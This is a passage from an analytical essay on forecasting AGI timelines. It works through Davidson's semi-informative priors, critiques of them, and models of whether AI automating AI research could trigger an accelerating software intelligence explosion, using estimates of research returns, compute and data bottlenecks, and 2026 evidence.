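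To turn 1/300 a year into a chance per trial, Davidson assumed that this figure was right for a field growing at a typical rate. He set that rate at 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014. AI had grown faster, with peer-reviewed papers increasing from 10,319 to 88,429 over twenty years, or about 11% a year. He used that rate for the whole period from 1956 to 2036. The trial counts follow from the two growth rates.

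| Period | Growth in total research | Trials per year | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 years of a typical field | 4.3% a year | 4.23 | 1,269 |
| AI, 1956 to 2020 | 11% a year | 10.49 | 671 |
| AI, 2020 to 2036 | 11% a year | 10.49 | 168 |

The first-trial chance is now 1/1,269, and the formula gives

$$P = \frac{168}{1{,}268 + 671 + 168} = \frac{168}{2{,}107} \approx 8.0\%$$

Davidson's table has 7.9%. The same method reproduces his results for other growth rates, including a 3.2% chance of AGI by 2036 if AI research grows by 3% a year and a 9.7% chance if it grows by 16%.

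### How much the early decades count

AI's past failures count for more in the new calculation, even though the field had few researchers in its early decades, but the forecast still rose from 4% to 8%. AI's 671 trials up to 2020 are equivalent to about 159 years in a typical field, so the record of failure became two and a half times as long. The next 16 years became equivalent to about 40, which raised the forecast by more than the extra failures lowered it. If AI research had grown at 4.3% a year, the forecast would have stayed at 4.2%.

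The early years count for so much because each trial is a 1% increase in total researcher-years. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 takes about 70 trials, and so does going from 100,000 to 200,000. Rosenblatt's, Widrow's and SRI's groups spent at most about 200 researcher-years on neural networks between 1958 and 1966. By Davidson's measure, a small community like theirs could complete as many trials in a few years as a worldwide industry does later.

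Even a large field therefore has to keep growing to produce many trials. This is a weaker conclusion than the claim that progress will be fast now that inputs are large. If the number of AI researchers had stopped growing in 2020, each year's work would still have added to total research, but by a smaller percentage. The period to 2036 would contain about 99 trials instead of 168, and the forecast would be 4.8%.

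The number of researchers has probably grown by more than 11% a year since Davidson wrote. Submissions to NeurIPS rose by about 18% a year from 2020 to 2025. If the number of researchers rose as fast, those five years contained about 60 trials instead of 52. The difference is small because a sudden increase in researchers raises the accumulated total of research effort only gradually.

If each researcher-year counted equally, the early decades would carry almost no weight in a forecast. With steady growth of 11% a year, only about 1.5% of the researcher-years worked by 2020 would have come before 1980. The 16 years from 2020 to 2036 would contain more than four times as many researcher-years as all earlier years combined. Someone who reasons this way can dismiss the long record of failure and expect the coming years to be far more productive.

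But the forecast depends heavily on how the forecaster sets the starting chance. In the calendar-year calculation, a starting chance of 1/300 implies both a 25% chance of AGI within 100 years and a 50% chance within 299. If researcher-years count equally in a field growing at 4.3% a year, a forecaster can match only one of these figures. Matching the 25% figure gives a 78% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036, while matching the 50% figure gives about 1%. The results differ so much because the first 299 years of such growth contain over 4,000 times as many researcher-years as the first 100.

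Davidson rejected equal counting partly because it puts almost all the probability in about twenty years, which seems overconfident for someone who doesn't know how hard AGI is. A forecaster using it would be just as confident about the following year even after a thousand years of exponentially growing effort had failed to produce AGI. Equal counting also fits the equation only if φ is exactly 1, which he found no evidence for, or if later percentage improvements are more likely than earlier ones to produce AGI.

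The history of machine learning gives another reason not to count researcher-years equally. A small number of early researchers came up with back-propagation, shared weights and many other ideas that today's systems still use, so an average year of their work may have contributed more than an average year now. But early work could contribute to later progress even if it had no chance of producing AGI at the time. A PDP-10 was too slow to train a modern language model, however clever the researchers were. Moravec's argument is about whether AGI could have been built then, and the percentage trials don't address it.

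Moravec's argument can be included in Davidson's model by starting the count of failures later. Davidson tried starting in 2000 as well as 1956. A machine capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second first cost as little as $1 billion in roughly 2000. Ignoring the 44 years before that raises the calendar-year forecast from 4.2% to 4.8% and the researcher-year forecast from 8% to 10%. The changes are small because the first-year chance, 1/300, was already low. With a first-year chance of 1/100 and 16% growth, the later start raises the forecast from 15% to 25%. So Moravec's case for dismissing the early failures matters mainly to people who were already optimistic.

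### Counting growth in training compute

Davidson's third kind of trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing that anyone has used to train an AI system. A tenfold increase contains about 231 such trials. To convert research into computing, he used Hernandez and Brown's finding that the computing needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years. Efficiency doubled about five and a half times in that period, while total research, growing at 11% a year, would have doubled once. He therefore treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of training compute.

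The 1,269 trials that set the starting chance become about 6,345. Davidson assumed that someone in 1956 could have spent $1 on computing for a training run. By 2020 computing had become 10¹¹ times cheaper, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million to train. Together, the lower price and higher spending increased the computing available for a training run tenfold 17.7 times over, which counts as about 4,090 failed trials. He assumed that computing would become another hundred times cheaper by 2036, and he considered two levels of future spending.

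| Cost of the largest training run by 2036 | Tenfold increases after 2020 | Trials after 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 3.3 | About 770 | 7% |
| $100 billion | 6.3 | About 1,470 | 12% |

Davidson's table gives 7% and 13%, and his central estimate from this method is about 10%. A thousand times more money doesn't quite double the chance, because it adds only three tenfold increases to a long history.

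His final estimate for compute trials was higher, about 15%, because he also included three calculations based on biology in the average. One assumes an even chance of AGI by the time a training run uses 10²⁴ operations, his rough figure for what a human brain does in thirty years. The other two exclude all failures before a training run reached 10²¹ operations, about two weeks of brain activity, on the grounds that developers would need at least that much to test a brain-sized program. GPT-3 had used 300 times that amount by 2020, so there were very few failures left to count.

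One of these late-starting calculations assumes a 50% chance of AGI by 10⁴¹ operations, an estimate of all the computing that nervous systems did during evolution. The other spreads an 80% chance evenly over the twenty tenfold steps from 10²¹ to 10⁴¹, or 4% a step. Ruling out the steps developers have already passed raises this to about 4.5%. Spending $100 million by 2036 would then give a 15% chance of AGI, and spending $100 billion would give 28%. Davidson said he didn't literally believe any of the biological hypotheses. Much of the increase from 10% to 15% came from the late start, so the result depends partly on the view that early computers were too small to count.

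Spending has already passed Davidson's lower assumption, which used $100 million as a conservative figure for 2036. In April 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that training GPT-4 had cost more than that, though he didn't say whether this included preliminary experiments. Total training compute has also grown quickly. If the trends described in the previous section continued, the largest systems of 2026 used between 2 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 70 to 700 times as much as GPT-3. In six years developers would have achieved between 55% and 85% of the growth that the lower assumption allowed for sixteen years. For a single training run to cost $100 billion, spending would still have to rise several hundredfold from the low hundreds of millions.

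Davidson combined the three kinds of trial by giving each an initial weight of 30% and reserving 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then shifted weight away from any version that had made AGI by 2020 look likely. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Varying the inputs within limits he considered reasonable gave 2036 figures between 1% and 18%.

### Objections to the trials

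The forecast depends heavily on which comparisons are used to set the first-trial chance, as Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out. This criticism is sound, although the article misstates Davidson's first-trial chance as 4%, which is his calendar-year result for the whole period to 2036. Someone who thinks AGI resembles a hard mathematical conjecture can start at 1/170, and someone who thinks it resembles the successful technologies on Davidson's list can start at 1/50. The history of AI doesn't help them choose, because no attempt to build AGI has succeeded.

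A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* went further and called the approach useless. The commenter doubted that a "first trial" was a clear-cut event with a sensible probability, let alone one related to the success of all later trials. Nobody could have built AGI in 1956, and researchers build on earlier work, so each year is not an independent trial.

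Davidson replied that a more realistic model gives similar results after a few decades. Suppose AGI requires two independent breakthroughs, each with a first-year chance of 1/100. Each then has an even chance of arriving within 100 years, so the chance of both is 25%, the same as in his original model. The chance of having both is 15.4% by 2020 and 20.0% by 2036. For someone who knows that at least one was missing in 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

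$$\frac{0.200 - 0.154}{1 - 0.154} \approx 5.4\%$$

This is slightly above the original 4.2%. Requiring a hundred breakthroughs raises the estimate to 6.9%, because if the 100-year chance is fixed, less of that chance can fall in the early years.

The reply works only for a forecaster who doesn't know how many breakthroughs are missing. Under Laplace's rule, a breakthrough that researchers have sought without success for 64 years has a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. If two independent breakthroughs are missing, the chance that both arrive by then is 4%, and for three it is under 1%. People who study AI systems disagree about what the systems lack, but most have some opinion, and that opinion could change their forecast more than anything in Davidson's tables.

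Academic reviewers had other complaints. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser thought that giving the final figure to a decimal place made vague inputs look precise. Another reviewer objected to using a single probability, because it can't distinguish a coin known to be fair from one nobody knows anything about. Both get 50%, but a few tosses should change the estimate only for the second. Davidson's imaginary successes partly address this, since they control how quickly the estimate changes, but his headline figure doesn't show how much confidence it deserves. Hanson (2020), in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, complained of mathematical papers whose key assumptions are scattered through the text, so readers have to search for them.

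Davidson acknowledged that his model ignores what AI systems can do, which may be its most serious weakness. He calculated that if nobody built AGI by the end of 2025, the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%. Yet METR's measure of task length rose about sixtyfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025, so the forecast would fall during a period of unusually rapid improvement. Davidson intended his result as a starting point, to which people would add evidence about AI systems. So much of that evidence is now available that the starting point matters much less than when he wrote.

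### Do large fields progress more smoothly?

The size of a field may affect how smoothly it progresses as well as how fast. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2021 discussion that big jumps are possible when only a few people work on something, but that progress becomes smoother in a large field because people quickly make the easy improvements. He therefore expected AI to improve fairly continuously and predictably from then on, though he didn't think this would make it safe.

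Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could advance suddenly, pointed to small startups that succeed where large companies have failed. A defender of Christiano's view could reply that such a startup was in a small field because no one else was working on its problem. But then the prediction depends on how the field is defined. When the Wright brothers flew, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships count. After any surprise in AI, someone could say that the winning approach had been a small field of its own.

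Other participants thought scale resolved part of this dispute. A startup can be huge compared with its founders and still tiny compared with the world economy, and none had become worth a trillion dollars within ten years. Successful startups also stand out more than the many that fail, so a fair test would average over all startups. One commenter suggested that a large field might be a result of smooth progress instead of its cause, because a field that offers many small, profitable improvements attracts a lot of people. In that case, the growth of AI research would be weak evidence about whether a big jump was still possible.

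Christiano's main answer was that new technologies usually start out worse than the ones they replace. In an important field, people notice a promising technology and invest in it before it takes the lead, so observers can follow two fairly smooth curves and see in advance that they will cross. He wasn't certain of this, and gave about a 30% chance that the world economy would double in a single year without first having doubled over four years, and a 10% to 20% chance of the more extreme kind of change that Yudkowsky expected.

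The history of machine learning partly supports each side. AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet contest was a jump. Neural networks were then a small field, as Christiano's view requires for a jump, but they beat the established methods in image recognition, a larger field. Speech recognition fits his view better, because it had sponsors and many competing groups and improved steadily for a long time. The transformer also fits better. It appeared when the field was already large, and if its advantage grew with computing power, as Gundlach and colleagues found, people had time to notice it.

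This disagreement affects how useful Davidson's method is. If large fields improve smoothly, trends in what AI systems can do are a better guide to the next few years than the fact that nobody has yet built AGI. If an approach that few people are working on could suddenly overtake the rest, those trends might give no warning, so ignoring them would do less harm to a forecast.

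## Forecasts of faster progress once AI does the research

In 1998 Robin Hanson described a plan to wait for cheap computers and then hire millions of researchers. It would have failed because nobody could have trained them in time. A company whose AI system did skilled research wouldn't have this problem, because it could run as many copies as its computers allowed. If a shortage of researchers held the field back for seventy years, such a system should speed up progress. It could also help build a better successor, which would speed up progress again. Forecasters call such sustained acceleration an intelligence explosion, a term from a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good. Davidson's 2021 forecast left out this feedback loop because it counted only human researchers.

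### When the loop speeds up and when it slows down

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, modelled the loop for the research group Forethought. They supposed that AI systems could do every task in AI software research while the stock of computer chips stayed fixed. They counted everything except hardware as software, including network designs, training methods and ways of choosing data.

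Research labour would then become plentiful very quickly. The computers used to train a leading system can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Eth and Davidson expect that to rise to millions within a few years. They estimate that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do AI software research, most of them not on leading systems. But the first AI systems to do this research might need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson guess that software efficiency, which now doubles about every six months, would double every month or two.

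Once AI does the research, every improvement would let the same chips run more AI researchers, but the next improvement would be harder to find. To show how these effects compete, Eth and Davidson imagine one AI researcher who writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles and the chips can run two AI researchers. Progress then slows if each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, and accelerates if it takes one and a half times as many.

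| Doubling | AI researchers | Slowing case: papers | Slowing case: months | Accelerating case: papers | Accelerating case: months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates if the work needed for each doubling of efficiency grows more slowly than the workforce, which doubles every time. In the accelerating case, the total time for all the doublings approaches eight months but never reaches it, however many there are, so the model implies infinite efficiency at eight months. Physical limits would stop progress before then, but nobody knows how far away they are.

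Eth and Davidson summarize the contest in one number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If A is the level of software and R is that total,

$$A \propto R^{\,r}$$

Davidson used the same relation in 2021, with 1/(1−φ) in place of r. Doubling A requires R to grow by a factor of 2 to the power 1/r, so each doubling takes that many times as much work as the last. Twice as many AI researchers share the work, so the time for each doubling changes by a factor of

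$$q = 2^{\,1/r-1}$$

Each doubling takes as long as the last when r is 1, less time when r is above 1, and more time when r is below 1. In the table, r is 0.63 in the slowing case and 1.71 in the accelerating case.

Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With r = 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves 32-fold in about 300 days. With r = 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the same improvement takes about 73 days. Eth and Davidson think the slower rate is roughly comparable to the recent pace of AI progress from software and hardware together. Progress could therefore stay fast for a year even if each doubling took longer than the last.

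### Estimating r from human research

Before AI does the research, forecasters can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of human research effort. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson use a study in which the median improvement was 28% a year. Between 1970 and 2014, the number of US programmers grew about 12-fold and the number of bachelor's degrees in computer science about 25-fold, which suggests that effort grew by around 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4. Eth and Davidson warn that the assumptions behind this estimate are questionable.

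They take their other estimates from Epoch AI.

| Subject | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by data needed | 1.6 |
| Programs that check whether logical conditions can all hold | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson's best guess for r in AI software is between 1 and 4. This is higher than most of these figures because they also count improvements that developers make after training and new abilities that efficiency measures miss. They think each could as much as double r, but they have no direct measurements of either.

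Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made new estimates for Epoch AI, using counts of published papers to measure research effort. Their central estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models ran from 1.2 to 1.9, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), but the uncertainty range included values below 1. Paper counts also miss work that crosses between subjects. For example, the transformer lets signals skip layers, a method that came largely from image recognition.

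They therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing from 2022 to 2025. In continuous annual rates, computing grew by 1.3, staff by 0.85 and software efficiency by 1.1. If computing made up two thirds of research spending, then

$$r = \frac{1.1}{\tfrac{2}{3}(1.3)+\tfrac{1}{3}(0.85)} \approx 0.96$$

Changing the measure of effort moves the estimate of r from above 1 to just below it. The company measure is also biased, because it omits outside researchers, whose work OpenAI learns from. If the number of outside researchers and their computing power grew more slowly than OpenAI's, as Ho and Whitfill think likely, including them would raise the estimate again.

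The formula itself may also fail when effort grows very quickly. Economists designed it for economies that grow by a few per cent a year, and it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. Real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

### Do chips show that ideas get too hard?

The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of components on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found falling research productivity in farming and other industries. On this evidence, a growing number of AI researchers might each achieve less and less.

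But r can be above 1 even when research productivity is falling. If chip density doubled every two years for about forty years, it doubled 20 times, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or about four doublings. That would make r about 5 for chips. Davidson's own estimates, which compare the price of computing with research spending, are about 7 for hardware in general and 5 for graphics chips. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly argues that progress can speed up in calendar time while each improvement takes more work, if more people work in parallel and share their results.

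Diminishing returns could still stop the loop later, since r has to fall as software approaches its limits. The loop could also stall if AI systems help with only part of the work. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of computing, and AI researchers can improve only the second. Making that stage ten times more efficient cuts total computing to 55% of the original amount, and removing it entirely cuts the total only to 50%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, therefore expects temporary spurts of progress as AI systems become useful for one kind of improvement after another.

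### Too few computers to test the ideas

A more serious objection is that AI researchers would have to share a fixed number of chips for their experiments. Historical estimates of r come from years when researchers' computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers in those estimates came from better machines. Ho and Whitfill correct for this using the product model. If computing has an exponent of two thirds, labour has an exponent of one third, and r falls to a third of its value when only labour grows. Their central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 then fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, well inside the range where progress slows.

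The result would be worse still if computing and labour were poor substitutes. Whitfill and Wu show that progress with fixed computing could then accelerate without limit only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves, which they consider implausible. They tried to measure how easily one replaces the other from how AI companies responded to changing prices, but got opposite answers depending on whether they assumed researchers need calculations or full-size experiments.

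Suppose, for example, that wages double, the price of a calculation falls to a tenth of what it was, and the largest training run grows a hundredfold. Relative to wages, a calculation now costs a twentieth as much, but an experiment the size of the largest run costs five times as much. Suppose also that the share of the company's budget spent on computing rises. If researchers need calculations, whatever the size of the experiment, the company has shifted its spending towards an input that became cheaper, as it would if computing easily replaced labour. If they need full-size experiments, it has shifted its spending towards an input that became more expensive, as it would if it couldn't do without those experiments.

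The data can't show which description is right. Whitfill and Wu assumed a constant ratio of research to training computing, so the number of full-size experiments could not vary, and they warn that this could badly distort their second estimate. They assumed a ratio of one to three. Cunningham and his co-authors cite a later estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs 10%, a ratio of nine to one. The wrong ratio would not matter if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

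Even a binding limit on computing might allow a large speed-up. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83, slightly below the product model's value of 1. If labour becomes unlimited and computing, with a weight of γ, stays fixed, research effort can rise by at most

$$\gamma^{-5}$$

With equal weights the limit is 32-fold, close to Davidson's 30-fold. Software efficiency that now doubles every six months would then double about every six days. But the limit falls to about 8-fold if computing has a weight of two thirds, and rises to 243-fold if the weight is one third. Computing could have a smaller weight if companies are already short of people, since their computing has grown faster than their staff.

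Eth and Davidson also expect better software to reduce the computing each experiment needs. If a laptop could train a model like GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. AIs doing research might also plan more carefully, catch mistakes before starting and stop a test as soon as the answer was clear. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing. But Whitfill and Wu point out that extrapolating from small experiments gives only a fixed advantage unless researchers keep getting better at it. More efficient software doesn't help either if companies also use it to train larger models and useful experiments have to grow with them.

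The history of machine learning suggests that at least some experiments have to grow. Karpathy found little or no benefit from rectified units and the transformer in networks the size of the 1989 digit reader, so even a million clever researchers might have rejected both ideas if they could only run tests that small. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls the overall evidence on computing mixed, because nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

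### Learning without human examples

In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson says he doesn't expect a shortage of data to stop AI researchers, because they can reuse the same data in every experiment and better software gets more out of it. He is more concerned about the data's quality. Companies now pay experts to demonstrate difficult work. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models. Once AI systems are better than the experts, they will have to produce better examples themselves, which takes more time and computing power.

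Another problem is that if an AI system invented a new method, its successors might be worse at using it than the old one. Current systems understand the transformer partly because people have written millions of explanations of it and programs that use it. No such material would exist for a replacement, and a few papers wouldn't be enough, because AI systems need many more examples than people do.

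Davidson argues that both problems would slow the loop without stopping its acceleration, because they make each step harder by about the same proportion. If every doubling in the accelerating case took 50% longer, the first three would take 3, 2.25 and 1.7 months instead of 2, 1.5 and 1.1. Each doubling would still take less time than the one before, and the total would approach 12 months instead of eight. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total.

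The conclusion depends on the handicap staying roughly constant. In this example, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. If the handicap grew by more than a third with each doubling, each would take longer than the last. Davidson gives reasons to expect a steady handicap but no measurements of it.

Banko and Brill's 2001 program got worse when it learned from too much text that it had labelled itself. It had no independent way to check its labels, whereas an AI system can check some of its work by running a program or verifying the answer to a mathematical problem. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the example of AlphaZero, which mastered chess in four hours by playing game after game. No rule determines which research question is worth pursuing in the way that the rules of chess determine who has won.

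Davidson thinks a related shortage of computing power threatens his forecast more than a shortage of data does. Some new methods work well only in larger training runs, and those runs couldn't grow much while the stock of chips was fixed. If this halved the speed of software progress, r would also halve, and central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would fall to 0.6 to 0.95. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that most past gains depended on larger training runs, so r may need to be reduced by more than half.

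### Faster research and a slow economy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that inventions change the economy only as fast as people and organizations adopt them. Factory owners, for example, took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because they first had to reorganize their factories around it. An AI company could use AI in its own research without waiting for others to adopt it, so slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't directly stop AI from speeding up AI research, but it would limit the revenue that pays for more chips.

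Cunningham and his co-authors also separate the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that most jobs require. AI systems might get much better at tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as making a program faster, while improving slowly at everything else. Cunningham's team cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Politics could slow growth too. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

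Davidson expects adoption to be much faster once AI systems can learn from as few examples as people do. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, the recordings would contain more than 300 years of experience. He thinks companies that refused to share such data would lose business to rivals that used AI. He guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the software explosion. However, factories took decades to adapt to electricity, even though it also offered competitive advantages. His estimate depends on AI systems being able to adjust to existing workplaces without companies having to rebuild those workplaces.

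### How strong the loop was by autumn 2026

Cunningham and his co-authors published a rough test of the loop in September 2026. They calculated how much a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to increase research effort for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year, so they set the return to research at 1. They also found that a 2.7-fold increase in computing raised the index by about 6.5 points, and assumed that better algorithms had the same effect. If x is the proportional increase in research effort per point, acceleration requires

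$$1 \times x \times 6.5 > 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x > 0.15$$

A better model would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15% for every point it gained. To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold increase in productivity, which works out to about 9% for each of the 16 points. Sustained acceleration would have required roughly a tenfold increase.

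The fourfold figure is probably too high, because engineers were judging their own productivity and because labour is only one input to research. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which over the same 16 points would mean only 2% to 4% a point. But the threshold may also be too high. Researchers still dispute how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, and one estimate that Cunningham and his co-authors list is tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same research inputs, that rate would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the engineers' figure would pass it.

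The average since early 2025 also hides a rising trend. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. In Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, its 2025 models did better than people half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. The companies chose to publish these figures, but the figures suggest that recent points on the index have each been worth more to research than earlier ones.

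In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads. The index rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, although people still supervised the work and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. Even if Claude had done 26% of the work instantly, and people had taken as long as before over the other 74%, the research would have gone only 1.35 times faster.

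Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic had already run into it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude wrote so much code that human review became the bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly models research as many tasks that can't easily replace one another, so the tasks AI does badly hold back the rest. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* replies that the remaining tasks need not stop the loop if AI systems learn to do them quickly enough.

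The writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he reads the scores of OpenAI's models on real research tasks as flat. Anthropic expects its gains to continue. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes three possible futures. In one, progress stalls, which Anthropic considers unlikely because it sees no flattening in the trends so far. In another, people still set the direction and 100 of them do the work of 10,000 or more, and the company thinks it is heading for this one. In the third, AI systems improve themselves without people.

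### What the 1970s can add

The compute objection depends on what happens when the number of researchers grows but their computing doesn't. The closest case in the early history is 1973 to 1978, when SIGART's membership grew 2.8-fold while the standard AI computer stayed at just under 1 MIPS. Computing per person fell unless laboratories bought computers as quickly as SIGART gained members. The 1980s are a less useful comparison because workstations gave many researchers more computing than they had got from a shared machine.

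In principle, data from such a period could make the uncertain correction for computing unnecessary. If total computing stays fixed, dividing the growth of software quality by the growth of research labour gives the effect of labour alone, and that figure already reflects any shortage of machines. But nobody measured the quality of AI programs on a consistent scale in the 1970s, and SIGART counted casual readers as well as researchers. Most of the field was also working on symbolic AI, so progress could have been slow because of poor ideas rather than too few computers.

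Better records still wouldn't settle the question, because a 2.8-fold increase in researchers is too small. The table shows how much total research effort would rise if computing stayed fixed and both inputs were weighted equally, for three values of the elasticity of substitution, σ.

| Increase in researchers | σ = 1 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | 1.67-fold | 1.63-fold | 1.47-fold |
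| 1,000-fold | 32-fold | 10-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 1 million-fold | 1,000-fold | 24-fold | 2.0-fold |

A historian would have to measure research effort in the 1970s to within about 3% to tell the first two values of σ apart. Yet those values give results that differ by a factor of about 40 for a million-fold increase in researchers. We can't learn from one modest increase how quickly the benefit of extra labour fades, and the weights may have changed since computing became cheaper.
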